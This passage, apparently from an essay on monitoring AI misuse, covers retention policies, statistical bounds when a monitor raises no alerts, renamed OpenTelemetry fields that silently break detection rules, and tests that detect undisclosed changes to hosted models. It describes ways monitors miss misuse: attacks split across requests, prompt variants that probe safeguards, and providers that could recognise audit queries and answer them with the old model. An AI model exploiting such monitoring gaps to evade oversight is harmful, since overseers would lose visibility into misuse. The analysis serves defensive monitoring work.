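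This limit is serious because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be split into requests that each look ordinary. A monitor could receive every request and still have poor coverage of this kind of misuse, because it never has the whole sequence at once.

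Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models in June 2026, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under this rule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added in November. Older models are exempt, and eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models under zero data retention (ZDR) while Anthropic introduces a replacement.

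Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes this replacement. The customer can keep the stored activity in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems look for patterns over time. Any flags go to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. This restores a detector's access to much of the data it needs. But a reliable total of confirmed misuse would then depend on each customer's judgement and on what it chose to share, just as the CyberTipline's totals depend on the companies that report.

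OpenAI has the same gap but proposes a different remedy. It says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for zero-data-retention customers judge each interaction on its own, and that some serious risks may appear only across several. It is testing Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find such patterns without keeping customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI and Anthropic agree that checking single requests isn't enough, but they differ over whether a developer needs stored data to offer its most advanced models safely. OpenAI's system is too new to settle that question.

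It isn't clear whether zero data retention (ZDR) hides a disproportionate share of misuse. Anthropic has to approve these arrangements, and the customers who want them include banks and hospitals, which probably misuse AI less than anonymous users do. But Anthropic also reports attempted misuse by people who had stolen business customers' credentials, and says this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. A thief with a ZDR customer's key would be using the service where Anthropic keeps the least data. Misuse could therefore be rare among ZDR customers and still include some of the most serious cases.

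A developer can also lack records when customers use its model through another company's cloud. Anthropic handles the data when customers use Claude through Microsoft Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS, but Amazon handles it when they use Bedrock, another Amazon service. Google likewise offers one version that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. How much use a developer can monitor can therefore depend on which of two similar products a customer picked from the same supplier.

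According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, except for customers with temporary zero data retention, and runs its own automated classifiers. Its staff may review what the classifiers flag, and Amazon does not share the stored text with the model developers. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, Amazon keeps only flagged traffic. If no single request in a slow campaign triggers a flag, Amazon would have stored text to analyse for Fable 5 but not for those OpenAI models.

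The arrangement for Claude has already changed once. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* quotes Amazon's terms from the launch of Fable 5 in June, which let customers use the model on Bedrock only if they agreed to share their prompts and its answers with Anthropic. Under the current policy, that text stays with Amazon. If Anthropic had been counting misuse from stored conversations on every platform, this change alone could have made the count fall.

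### What zero alerts can prove

Suppose a company's monitor has checked 10,000 sessions and found no misuse. How much misuse could there still be? Let $n$ be the number of sessions that took place and $p$ the true misuse rate. Let $d$ be the overall probability that the monitor detects a misuse session, which is coverage times recall. Each session then has a probability $pd$ of producing a true alert, and the chance that none of them does is

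$$(1-pd)^n \approx e^{-npd}.$$

The 95 percent upper bound is the misuse rate at which this result would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\ln 20}{nd} \approx \frac{3}{nd}.$$

Statisticians call the version with perfect detection the rule of three. For 10,000 sessions, the bound depends on $d$ as follows:

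| Detection probability $d$ | Upper bound on the misuse rate | Misuse sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 0.72 | 0.042% | about 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 300 |
| Unknown | None | No limit |

The value 0.72 comes from the earlier example, with a coverage of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8. Even that fairly good monitor can't show that misuse is below one session in 10,000, the rate in the example, because that would take about 42,000 sessions without a true alert. If the company doesn't know $d$, it can't bound the misuse rate, however many sessions it checks, because a monitor that receives nothing would also report no misuse. The company can estimate $d$ with planted events, which are harmless test cases sent through the real data path.

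"Zero alerts" should mean zero confirmed alerts, because a working monitor also raises false alarms. With a false positive rate of 0.001 and coverage of 0.9, it should raise about nine in 10,000 sessions. If false alarms arrive independently, the chance of getting none is about one in 8,000. A complete absence of alerts is therefore better evidence of a broken feed than of good behaviour. The usual nine false alarms would show that some records are arriving, but not that the records of misuse are among them.

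If $m = nc$ is the number of usable recorded sessions and $h$ is recall, the bound becomes $3/(mh)$. A company can count its recorded sessions, so it can calculate this bound without knowing coverage if it knows the recall. But the bound applies to all sessions only if records are lost at random, so that misuse is as likely to leave a record as anything else.

If coverage is 0.9 for sessions in general but 0.3 for misuse, the true value of $d$ is $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. The correct bound for 10,000 sessions is then 0.125 percent, three times the figure the company would get from its average coverage. The company couldn't discover this mistake by counting records, because the total would be almost the same whether coverage of misuse was 0.3 or 0.9.

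The calculation also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, which they aren't if an outage or an excluded product causes them. Suppose one laptop in ten sends no telemetry, and all the misuse comes from one employee, who accounts for 40 of the 10,000 sessions and uses a single laptop. If each session had its own 72 percent chance of detection, the monitor would almost certainly catch at least one. But there is a 10 percent chance that the employee's laptop sends no telemetry, in which case all 40 sessions would go unrecorded. The company would then report a misuse rate of at most 0.042 percent, when the true rate was 0.4 percent.

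## Renamed fields and replaced models

Counting incoming records can reveal some losses, but not a change in what the records mean. The party that controls the data may rename a field or replace the model that produces a score. In both cases, records still arrive on time and in normal numbers, and a monitor built around the old meaning keeps running.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls an input signal unstable if it changes its behaviour "qualitatively or quantitatively" over time. A system that relies on such a signal has an unstable data dependency. The instability is implicit when the signal comes from another machine-learning model that updates, or from a lookup table that depends on changing data. It is explicit when different teams own the signal and the system that uses it, because the signal's owners can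 then change it at any time.

Even an improvement to the signal can do harm. Suppose a vendor's risk score has always been too low, and a security team has set a low alert threshold to compensate. If the vendor corrects the score without telling the team, the team will get many false alarms.

An undeclared consumer is a system "silently using the output of a given model" as its input, without the model's operator knowing. Sculley and colleagues had in mind predictions that one team writes to a log and another team reads. A customer's detection rules are similar. Anthropic knows that customers receive its telemetry, but it can't know which fields their rules depend on, so it can't tell which changes will break those rules.

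### A rule that stops matching

OpenTelemetry, the standard that carries Elastic's Claude telemetry, also publishes conventions for naming the fields in records of AI use. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* still labels them "Development". Its *Gen AI* lists several fields that the project has renamed or removed, and now refers readers to a separate repository for the current definitions.

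| Old field or value | Current field or value |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.system` | `gen_ai.provider.name` |
| `xai`, as the value for the company xAI | `x_ai` |
| `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` |
| `gen_ai.usage.completion_tokens` | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
| `gen_ai.prompt` and `gen_ai.completion` | No direct replacement |

Consider an invented rule for a company that hasn't approved xAI's models. It raises an alert when someone sends one of them a very long prompt, which might contain a confidential document:

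```
gen_ai.system = "xai"
AND gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens > 50000
```

Then a developer updates the software that writes the records. The next long prompt produces a record with `gen_ai.provider.name` set to `x_ai` and `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` set to 80,000. The rule should catch it, but neither field in the rule is in the record. Log databases commonly treat a missing field as a failure to match rather than an error, so the search finishes normally and returns nothing. An engineer who corrects only the two field names will still get nothing, because the provider's value has changed too.

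If the company instead raises an alert whenever `gen_ai.system` is anything other than `openai`, the effect of the rename depends on the database. Some databases will treat a missing field as different from `openai` and flag every session. Others will return no results, so the rule will raise no alerts.

In the first case, the monitor's coverage for this rule has fallen to zero, although every record still arrives. The drop will probably be partial at first, because a company's programs rarely all update on the same day. If programs that account for 40 percent of the relevant use have switched to the new names, alerts fall by about 40 percent.

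### The opt-in setting and its limits

OpenTelemetry has a plan to prevent ordinary software updates from renaming fields. Libraries that follow version 1.36.0 or earlier of its conventions should keep sending the names they already send, and should offer a setting called `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. Customers get the new names only if they set it to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`.

The plan only advises the people who write these libraries, and it covers only libraries that already existed. A company that adds a newly written agent may receive the new names from that agent and the old names from everything else. Whoever runs each program also controls the setting, and that is often not the security team.

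Customers who opt in get the new names instead of the old ones. The same session never appears under both, so customers can't use it to check that a rewritten rule catches what the old rule caught. The setting also requests the latest experimental version that a library supports, so a later update can rename the fields again.

A team can write its rule to accept either name, which is sensible but can hide a new fault. Sculley and colleagues describe a system that keeps both old and new product numbers during a transition. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, but the model still depends on them for some products. In the same way, a rule with a typo in its new half would keep raising alerts from the old half until the last old library disappeared.

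A field can also mislead while its name stays the same. OpenTelemetry warns that recording software fills in `gen_ai.provider.name` from the information it has and may not identify the real provider, because customers can reach several companies' models through OpenAI's client libraries. It also says that the input token count should include cached tokens, which represent text the provider has kept from an earlier request. If a library that had left these out began to include them, its customers would see reported usage rise without anyone sending more text.

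### Prompts in a separate table

Azure Monitor, Microsoft's service for collecting logs, has a new store for traces, the linked records from each request. According to a post under Microsoft's *azure monitor* tag, the store preserves OpenTelemetry's field names and schema. This makes the data easier to move between products, but a customer's saved searches can break if OpenTelemetry renames a field or changes the schema.

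In November 2026, Microsoft also gave customers a way to change where prompts and responses are stored. Posts under Microsoft's *application insights* tag announce "protected tables", a preview feature that puts this content under its own access controls. Customers must set up both the protection and the routing that sends content to the protected table. They have good reason to want this, because Microsoft warned in June documentation that anyone with a general log-reading role could view trace data, which might include personal data or customers' content.

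A tool that looks for prompts in their old location could lose them. KQL Search, a public collection of queries for Microsoft's logs, includes one that lists prompts caught by a company's own blocklist. It reads them from a general table called AppDependencies. If the company starts logging its prompts elsewhere, this query might still find the blocklist's verdicts but show blanks in place of the prompts. A query that searched the text of prompts in that table would find no new matches.

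The repair is simple for anyone who knows about the change. Microsoft documents a table for generative-AI content with columns for input messages, output messages, and the arguments and results of tool calls. Each row includes its trace identifiers, so a monitoring tool can join the text to the other records. The monitoring tool would need a new query and permission to read the protected table. It would also have to keep searching the old table for earlier months, because protecting new content doesn't affect copies already stored elsewhere.

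Here the company's own cloud team makes the change, using an option that Microsoft supplies. The security team may be an undeclared consumer of the cloud team's table, so the cloud team could switch on the protection without realising that a detection rule reads from that table.

A second preview feature masks personal data such as email addresses and US Social Security numbers in the logs. A rule that looks for employees pasting Social Security numbers into a chatbot would no longer match the masked numbers. Microsoft says masking isn't guaranteed to remove all sensitive content, so the rule might still catch a few numbers and appear to work.

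### A hospital replaces its record software

Unlike these cases, a hospital's change of software comes with a measurement of how much worse a monitor became. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the CareVue system in its intensive care units with one called MetaVision. The staff kept measuring the same things, but the new system stored every measurement under a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

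Many researchers train prediction models on a public version of this hospital's records that hides the real dates. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, got permission to use the real year of each record, so they could train models on earlier patients and test them on later ones. They used the first intensive-care stay of 21,877 patients, with seven demographic features and 181 laboratory results and vital signs. The models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would exceed three days.

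The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. They tested four types of model, ranging from a simple statistical method (logistic regression) to neural networks designed for sequences (LSTM and GRU-D). For each year from 2003, they retrained every model on all the data from previous years.

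They compared raw codes with a version in which experts had grouped the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts. The results for predicting death were:

| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
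| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Each drop is the difference between the first test year and the worst later year, so it includes the effects of any other changes in care or record-keeping. But models that used raw codes got worse rapidly in 2008, when the software changed. For predicting long stays, the score of the random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) fell by at most 0.10 with raw codes and 0.03 with grouped ones.

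Grouping helped because it linked the old and new codes. A model trained on CareVue records had learned what high or low values of item 211, the old heart rate code, implied. After the switch, that item was empty for every new patient, as if nobody had measured a heart rate, while the real values arrived under a code the model had not learned to use. The experts put both codes under "heart rate" and converted measurements to common units, so the model received the same kind of input before and after the change.

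Automatic methods did less well. Grouping codes by matching their written descriptions to a medical dictionary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models. A standard statistical method for compressing the data did worse than the raw codes. Most of the models did not recover quickly with yearly retraining, because the new codes at first made up only a small part of the accumulated data. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new records.

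The study is better evidence that a maintained mapping can repair the break caused by a switch between systems than that any mapping can prevent it. The experts built their groups from a dataset that already contained both systems' codes. In a live hospital, someone would have had to add item 220045 to the heart-rate group by the day it came into use. For a monitor of AI use, the equivalent would be a list that puts `gen_ai.system` and `gen_ai.provider.name` under one concept, "provider", with a person responsible for keeping it current.

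Nestor and colleagues also show how an ordinary test can miss the problem. When they shuffled all the years together before dividing the records into training and test sets, the random forest scored 0.82 with raw codes. When they tested it year by year on future patients, it averaged 0.76 and varied far more. Shuffling had put records from both systems into the training set, but a model deployed before 2008 could not have trained on both. A company that validates its monitor on a random sample of last year's sessions could overestimate its performance on future sessions for the same reason.

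### When the monitor is a hosted model

Many monitors are AI models. A company might send each session to a large language model through a provider's API, the interface that lets one program use another, and ask for a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The provider can then change the monitor directly, even if the logs it reads stay the same.

A small shift in scores can greatly change the number of flags. In the earlier invented example, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.001 produced 972 flags at a coverage of 0.9. If a new version of the model scored harmless sessions slightly higher, and the false positive rate rose to 0.002, the monitor would produce about 1,872 flags, and misuse would seem to have nearly doubled.

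Sculley and colleagues suggest freezing a versioned copy of an unstable signal and using it until someone has fully checked an update. However, the copy may go stale, and somebody has to maintain several versions. AI providers typically offer something similar by letting customers choose a fixed version of a model, but customers can't inspect what runs under that version's name. A provider might change its hardware, quietly substitute a compressed version to save money, or retrain the model to resist a new form of abuse.

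*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to detect such changes from outside. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and before each one it gives every possible token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the text. These log probabilities reveal much more about the model than the chosen token does.

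The test works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the top candidates. Depending on the provider, there are between 5 and 20 of them.
2. The auditor repeats this $N$ times in each of two periods. Repetition is necessary because the numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because a server processes several customers' requests together.
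3. For each candidate token $i$, the auditor averages its log probability in each period, giving $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. If a token is missing from one response's top candidates, the lowest value in that response stands in for it.
4. The auditor averages the absolute differences over all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

5. To find out whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce, the auditor mixes the $2N$ responses, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates $S$, many times over. The share of random splits with a value at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

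The null hypothesis is that both periods have the same distribution of log probabilities. If so, it shouldn't matter which response came from which period, and the real $S$ should be similar to the shuffled ones. A very small p-value is evidence that the distribution changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open-weight models and 290 altered copies of them, using ten responses from each model in a comparison. The alterations included further training, random noise and the removal of some of the weights (the numbers learned in training). The method could reliably detect a single step of ordinary further training on one example. It could also detect the removal of about 0.1 percent of a model's weights, whereas a rival method that compares longer answers could detect removal only when half the weights were gone. Across all the alterations, its AUROC was 0.915, against 0.670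 for that rival and 0.878 for a test based on algebra questions. However, retraining with LoRA, which makes much smaller changes to a model, was hard to detect with all three tests.

At OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1, the cost is $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the other two. These figures assume one sample per prompt each hour, so collecting the ten responses needed for one side of the comparison takes ten hours.

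### What the live tests found

The researchers then queried 189 live model endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer particular models) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, which a customer might expect to be the most stable because the original files are public.

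The live alarm was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, the researchers compared each 24-hour window with the one before and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1 means the tokens' probabilities had shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average, probably far more than one step of training would cause. The 37 suspected changes may therefore leave out many smaller ones.

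OpenAI had no large changes on 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year, and this limit would be higher if a company tends to change several endpoints at once.

No provider confirmed any of the 37. Lambda and Nebius AI told the researchers that they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

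The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. OpenRouter gives access to many companies' models, but only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach there returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which made the one-token query impossible there. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the test queries and keep answering them with the old model.

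### Detecting a change from text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that doesn't need log probabilities. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. The auditor sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero or the lowest value available. The model then gives the same first token every time for most prompts, but varies between the tied tokens for a border input. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

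To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then sends up to five of these prompts 50 times each to measure how often each answer normally appears. Each daily or hourly check then needs only three more answers per prompt.

In its simplest form, the test again starts from the hypothesis that nothing has changed, and rejects it if a token appears in one set of answers but not the other. If $k$ tokens are tied and the two sets contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ answers, the chance of a false alarm is at most

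$$k\sum_{j=1}^{2}\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{n_j}.$$

With two tied tokens, 50 reference answers and three new ones, this comes to 25 percent, the same as the chance that three coin tosses all land the same way. Ten new answers would bring it down to about 0.2 percent. Missed changes are much less of a problem in the usual case, where the tie breaks and one token dominates, because the 50 reference answers will almost certainly have included both tokens.

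One prompt with three answers would raise many false alarms, so the researchers average over several prompts. They measure how far the new answers have moved from the reference on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). In laboratory tests on nine open-weight models, this method achieved an AUROC of 0.9 overall and 0.87 for a single step of training.

Hourly checks with the new method would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best earlier text-only method needed $67 to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking costs $0.14, but it makes one query an hour while the new method makes 15, so the cost per query is about the same.

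The researchers checked 53 endpoints on live services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That works out to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the second study covered cheaper endpoints and used a different threshold.

One of the eight changes has outside confirmation. Together AI's public changelog for 29 January records that the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different Mistral model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name and received answers from the new model. Two other changes may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model.

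The method doesn't work everywhere. A separate search of 131 endpoints, which excluded the more expensive models, found border inputs on 78 percent. Two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock hid the model's reasoning, so the first token never reached the customer.

### A changed model can be a better or a worse monitor

Neither method measures how well a model detects misuse. The letter "x" contains no misuse, and an alarm doesn't show whether the provider changed the model, its instructions or the computers it runs on. Some changes are harmless. The first study detected a change on one endpoint run by the company Chutes, where the tokens looked different but their probabilities stayed the same. The likely cause was a superficial change in how the provider's software turned tokens into text.

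Even a more capable replacement can damage a monitor. Suppose the old model gave every misuse session a score between 60 and 90, and the company flags any session that scores at least 50. A new model halves every session's score. The sessions stay in the same order, so the AUROC, which depends only on that order, is unchanged. But every misuse session now scores between 30 and 45, so recall at the old threshold drops to zero. The company could discover the problem by running labeled sessions through the new model, and then restore the monitor by lowering the threshold to 25.

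A harmful change can also escape these tests. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A fault of that size can move the average distance in the border-input test by at most 0.16. With a two-way tie and three answers per prompt, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.25, so the total would be at most about 0.41, below the researchers' threshold of 0.5 for a live change.

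## Telling a change in the data from a change in the world

If a company's monitor confirms 72 cases of misuse in March and 48 in April, people may have misused AI less, or the monitor may have caught a smaller share of the misuse because of an update, a renamed field or a new scoring model. The two counts fit both explanations equally well, so the company needs other information to choose between them.

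### Why one series can't settle it

Let $P_t$ be the number of misuse sessions that take place in month $t$. Let $r_t$ be the share of them that the monitor both records and flags, which is coverage times recall, and let $O_t$ be the number of confirmed cases. The argument has three premises:

1. The monitor's output is the true amount of misuse times the share it catches, so $O_t = P_t r_t$.
2. The analyst has only $O_t$, and knows neither $P_t$ nor $r_t$ from another source.
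3. A statistical test always gives the same result for the same data.

The conclusion is that no test on $O_t$ alone can separate a change in misuse from a change in the monitor. The proof takes three lines:

- Suppose that $O_t = P_t r_t$ in every month.
- Pick any other series $r'_t$ above 0 and no greater than 1, and let $P'_t = O_t / r'_t$.
- Then $P'_t r'_t = O_t$ in every month, so the second history produces the same data as the first, and any test gives the same result for both.

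In the example, misuse could have stayed at 100 sessions a month while the share caught fell from 0.72 to 0.48. Or the share caught could have stayed at 0.72 while misuse fell from 100 sessions to about 67.

A change in how often people report events can look exactly like a change in how often the events happen, even in the random variation of the counts. Bradshaw and Blei (2024) explain why in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*. If the true number of events follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent events) with mean $\lambda$, and people report each event with probability $p$, the reported number is also Poisson, with mean $\lambda p$. An average of 100 events with half reported therefore gives the same average count, and the same variation from year to year, as an average of 500 with a tenth reported. American colleges reported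 nearly 50 percent more assaults in 2018 than in 2014. This could be bad news, because more assaults took place, or good news, because more students came forward.

Statistical software may still give an answer. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) plots how well different population sizes fit a single count of 100. The best fit is a population of 100, with nobody missing, but this result comes from the formula and is not evidence that the count is complete.

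Adding explanatory variables doesn't solve the problem either. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) notes that its model alone can't determine whether a variable affects the true count or the reporting. For example, if flags rise with the number of new staff, new staff may misuse AI more, or they may have newer laptops on which the telemetry works.

### Sudden drops, release dates and limits on growth

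A sudden drop can often be attributed to a change in the data, because thousands of people don't usually change their habits overnight. But this inference relies on knowledge about people that isn't in the series. It is also less reliable for AI than for flu, because one person with an automated agent can start or stop thousands of sessions in a day. And it doesn't help with gradual changes to the data, such as a new default that reaches one laptop at a time.

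A jump that coincides with a known release date is better evidence that the data changed, if releases are rare. Google made 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012, an average of 1.4 a day, so a jump on any date would have fallen close to one of them. A release can also change what people do, as when a new feature brings in new users on the same day that it alters the logs.

Even when a change in data collection is known to have had an effect, its date doesn't show how large the effect was. On 30 December 2021, as the Omicron variant of Covid spread, the Canadian region of Peel restricted laboratory tests to high-risk groups. This was certain to lower the share of infections reported, but infections were changing too, so the date and the case counts alone couldn't show by how much. *Omicron COVID-19 Case Estimates Based on Previous SARS-CoV-2 Wastewater Load* used the virus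 in sewage to estimate how many cases the old testing rules would have found. On 11 January the region reported 1,160 cases, against an estimate of 7,515, with a 95 percent interval from 2,871 to 19,672. The reported share had therefore dropped to about 15 percent of its earlier level, with a range of 6 to 40 percent.

An analyst may also have beliefs about how fast misuse can grow. Changes multiply in the same way as levels do:

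$$\frac{O_2}{O_1} = \frac{P_2}{P_1} \times \frac{r_2}{r_1}.$$

If confirmed cases triple in a month and misuse can't grow by more than half in that time, the share caught must have at least doubled. A monitor that already catches 80 percent of misuse can raise its count by at most a quarter through better detection, because it can't catch more than 100 percent. If its count triples, misuse must have grown at least 2.4-fold. A rise in a good monitor's count can therefore be strong evidence that misuse rose. A fall in the count can't by itself establish that misuse fell, because the share caught can drop all the way to zero.

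These bounds are only as reliable as their inputs. The 80 percent figure has to come from a separate test, and nobody has a well-founded limit on how fast AI misuse can grow. Vague assumptions can't replace these numbers. Bradshaw and Blei cite a 1998 result by Moreno and Giron in which standard "uninformative" assumptions led to an infinite expected number of true events. Bradshaw and Blei instead based their assumptions on national crime surveys, which served as a "tiebreaker", so their finding that students' reporting rates rose depends partly on those surveys.

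Epidemiologists can sometimes use the way a disease spreads to estimate how many infections go unreported. Suppose each infected person infects two others, and everyone in a town of 10,000 is susceptible at first. In the simplest model, the number of people infected at the same time peaks when half the town has caught the disease. If doctors have reported 1,000 cases by then, they are reporting one infection in five. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) gives conditions under which this reasoning works once an outbreak has passed its early growth. But Mielke and Christiansen (2023), in *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, prove for a closely related model that even a constant level of under-reporting can go undetected. They recommend testing blood donors or a large random sample of people.

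The two results probably differ because they assume different things are known. The calculation for the town fails if some people were already immune or if people began to avoid each other. A similar calculation can't yet be done for AI misuse, because it has no comparable law of spread and nobody knows how many potential misusers there are.

Each of these objections works only because it adds a fact from outside the series. They narrow the possible explanations, sometimes usefully, but they don't refute the proof.

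### Comparing independent sources

Suppose the company also finds misuse through its endpoint security log, which records what runs on each laptop. If both sources observe the same misuse, dividing one count by the other cancels it:

$$\frac{O^{(1)}_t}{O^{(2)}_t} = \frac{P_t\, r^{(1)}_t}{P_t\, r^{(2)}_t} = \frac{r^{(1)}_t}{r^{(2)}_t}.$$

In January the AI telemetry yields 80 cases and the endpoint log 40. In February each yields 40. The ratio has dropped from 2 to 1, and a change in misuse can't explain that, so at least one source has changed. But the ratio doesn't show which one:

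| | Misuse sessions | Share caught by telemetry | Share caught by endpoint log |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| February, if the telemetry got worse | 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| February, if the endpoint log got better | 50 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If both counts had fallen by half, the ratio would have stayed at 2. That would suggest a real fall in misuse, unless a single fault had reduced both counts, such as a network fault that blocked both kinds of record from the same laptops.

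Researchers have made several comparisons of this kind for Covid. *When Testing Went Quiet, the Sewers Kept Talking* (Javanmardi, Neusser and colleagues, 2026) compared virus levels in Munich's sewage with officially reported cases over five years. The ratio of virus to cases stayed near its baseline while testing was mandatory and rose markedly after the mandate ended in March 2023. It fell back in the next two winters, when more ill people went to a doctor, and rose again each spring. The ratio could also have risen because infected people shed more virus, but the date of the policy change and the seasonal pattern make a fall in testing much more likely.

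A second source can also stop being useful. In the same study, Google searches for "corona" correlated with coronavirus levels in sewage (about 0.8) at four of six sites between the first and second lockdowns. The correlation weakened in every later period.

When two data sources diverge, a third can help identify which one changed. *Expansion of wastewater-based disease surveillance to improve health equity* (Kadonsky, Naughton and colleagues, 2023) compared virus levels in sewage, reported cases and hospital patients in three Californian communities. From one wave of infection to another in 2022, the average ratio of cases to sewage virus fell from 4.7 to 0.8. The ratio of hospital patients to sewage virus fell from 0.5 to 0.3, with an uncertainty about as large as the figures.

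If only the sewage measurements had changed, both ratios would have fallen by the same proportion. Instead, reported cases per hospital patient fell from about 9 to under 3. Either the disease had become much more severe, which is unlikely in a population with rising vaccination rates, or people were reporting fewer of their infections. Kadonsky and colleagues suspect that more people were using home tests, whose results never reached officials, and that fewer were willing to get tested.

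The sewage data may also have been distorted, because two of the communities switched laboratories on 1 May 2022, between the waves. In the third, Davis, the first laboratory kept testing while the second also tested samples from the same plant for five months. Their results nearly matched, with the second laboratory's slightly higher, and the ratio of cases to sewage virus fell in Davis too. The switch therefore can't explain the whole decline. OpenTelemetry's opt-in setting doesn't allow this kind of overlap.

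The company could use employees' own reports as a third source. Suppose there are 20 reports in both months. If the telemetry is sound, misuse must have halved while the endpoint log and the employees both became twice as good at finding it. If each source has an independent 5 percent chance of changing in a given month, a change in the telemetry alone is 19 times as likely as a change in only the other two, even without requiring those two to change by the same amount. This advantage disappears if one event could affect both the endpoint log and the employees' reports, such as a training course that teaches staff to report misuse and to keep their security software switched on.

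### Negative controls

A negative control is something that the monitor measures in the same way as misuse but that should not have changed. Suppose the scheduler's own records show that the company's agents run 3,000 scheduled backup jobs a month. The telemetry shows 2,700 of them in March and 1,800 in April, so its coverage of these jobs fell from 0.9 to 0.6. If misuse sessions lost records at the same rate, dividing the 72 confirmed cases in March and the 48 in April by each month's coverage gives 80 for both months, which means the whole fall in confirmed cases came from the missing records.

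Sewage researchers compare the concentration of the Covid virus with that of a plant virus that people excrete after eating peppers. People in a region eat peppers at a fairly steady rate, so if rain doubles the volume of sewage, both concentrations halve and their ratio stays the same. The Californian laboratories also added a known amount of a cattle virus to each sample to measure how much of it they recovered, which is closer to a planted event. Gray's counts of "red", "blue" and "yellow" in scientific papers served the same purpose as the pepper virus.

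Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, stress that detection of a control must depend on the same things as detection of the outcome of interest. One of their examples is a study of a drug that raises potassium in the blood. Patients who stay on the drug have more blood tests, so doctors may find more cases of high potassium even if the drug causes none. The study used bone fractures as a control. But people with a fracture go to hospital because it hurts, whether or not they have regular blood tests, so finding no difference in fractures couldn't rule out the bias. Núñez and Matthews suggest using another blood measurement that the drug doesn't affect, such as cholesterol.

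The backup jobs have a similar weakness. If they run on servers, they can't be used to detect a fault on laptops. They would also have missed Anthropic's change to Cowork's events, because each job would still have produced events, but without the text of its commands. A better control for a rule that searches shell commands is a harmless command that developers use constantly, such as `git status`. If its monthly count falls from 200,000 to 30,000 while the number of developers stays the same, the monitor has probably lost the text it searches.

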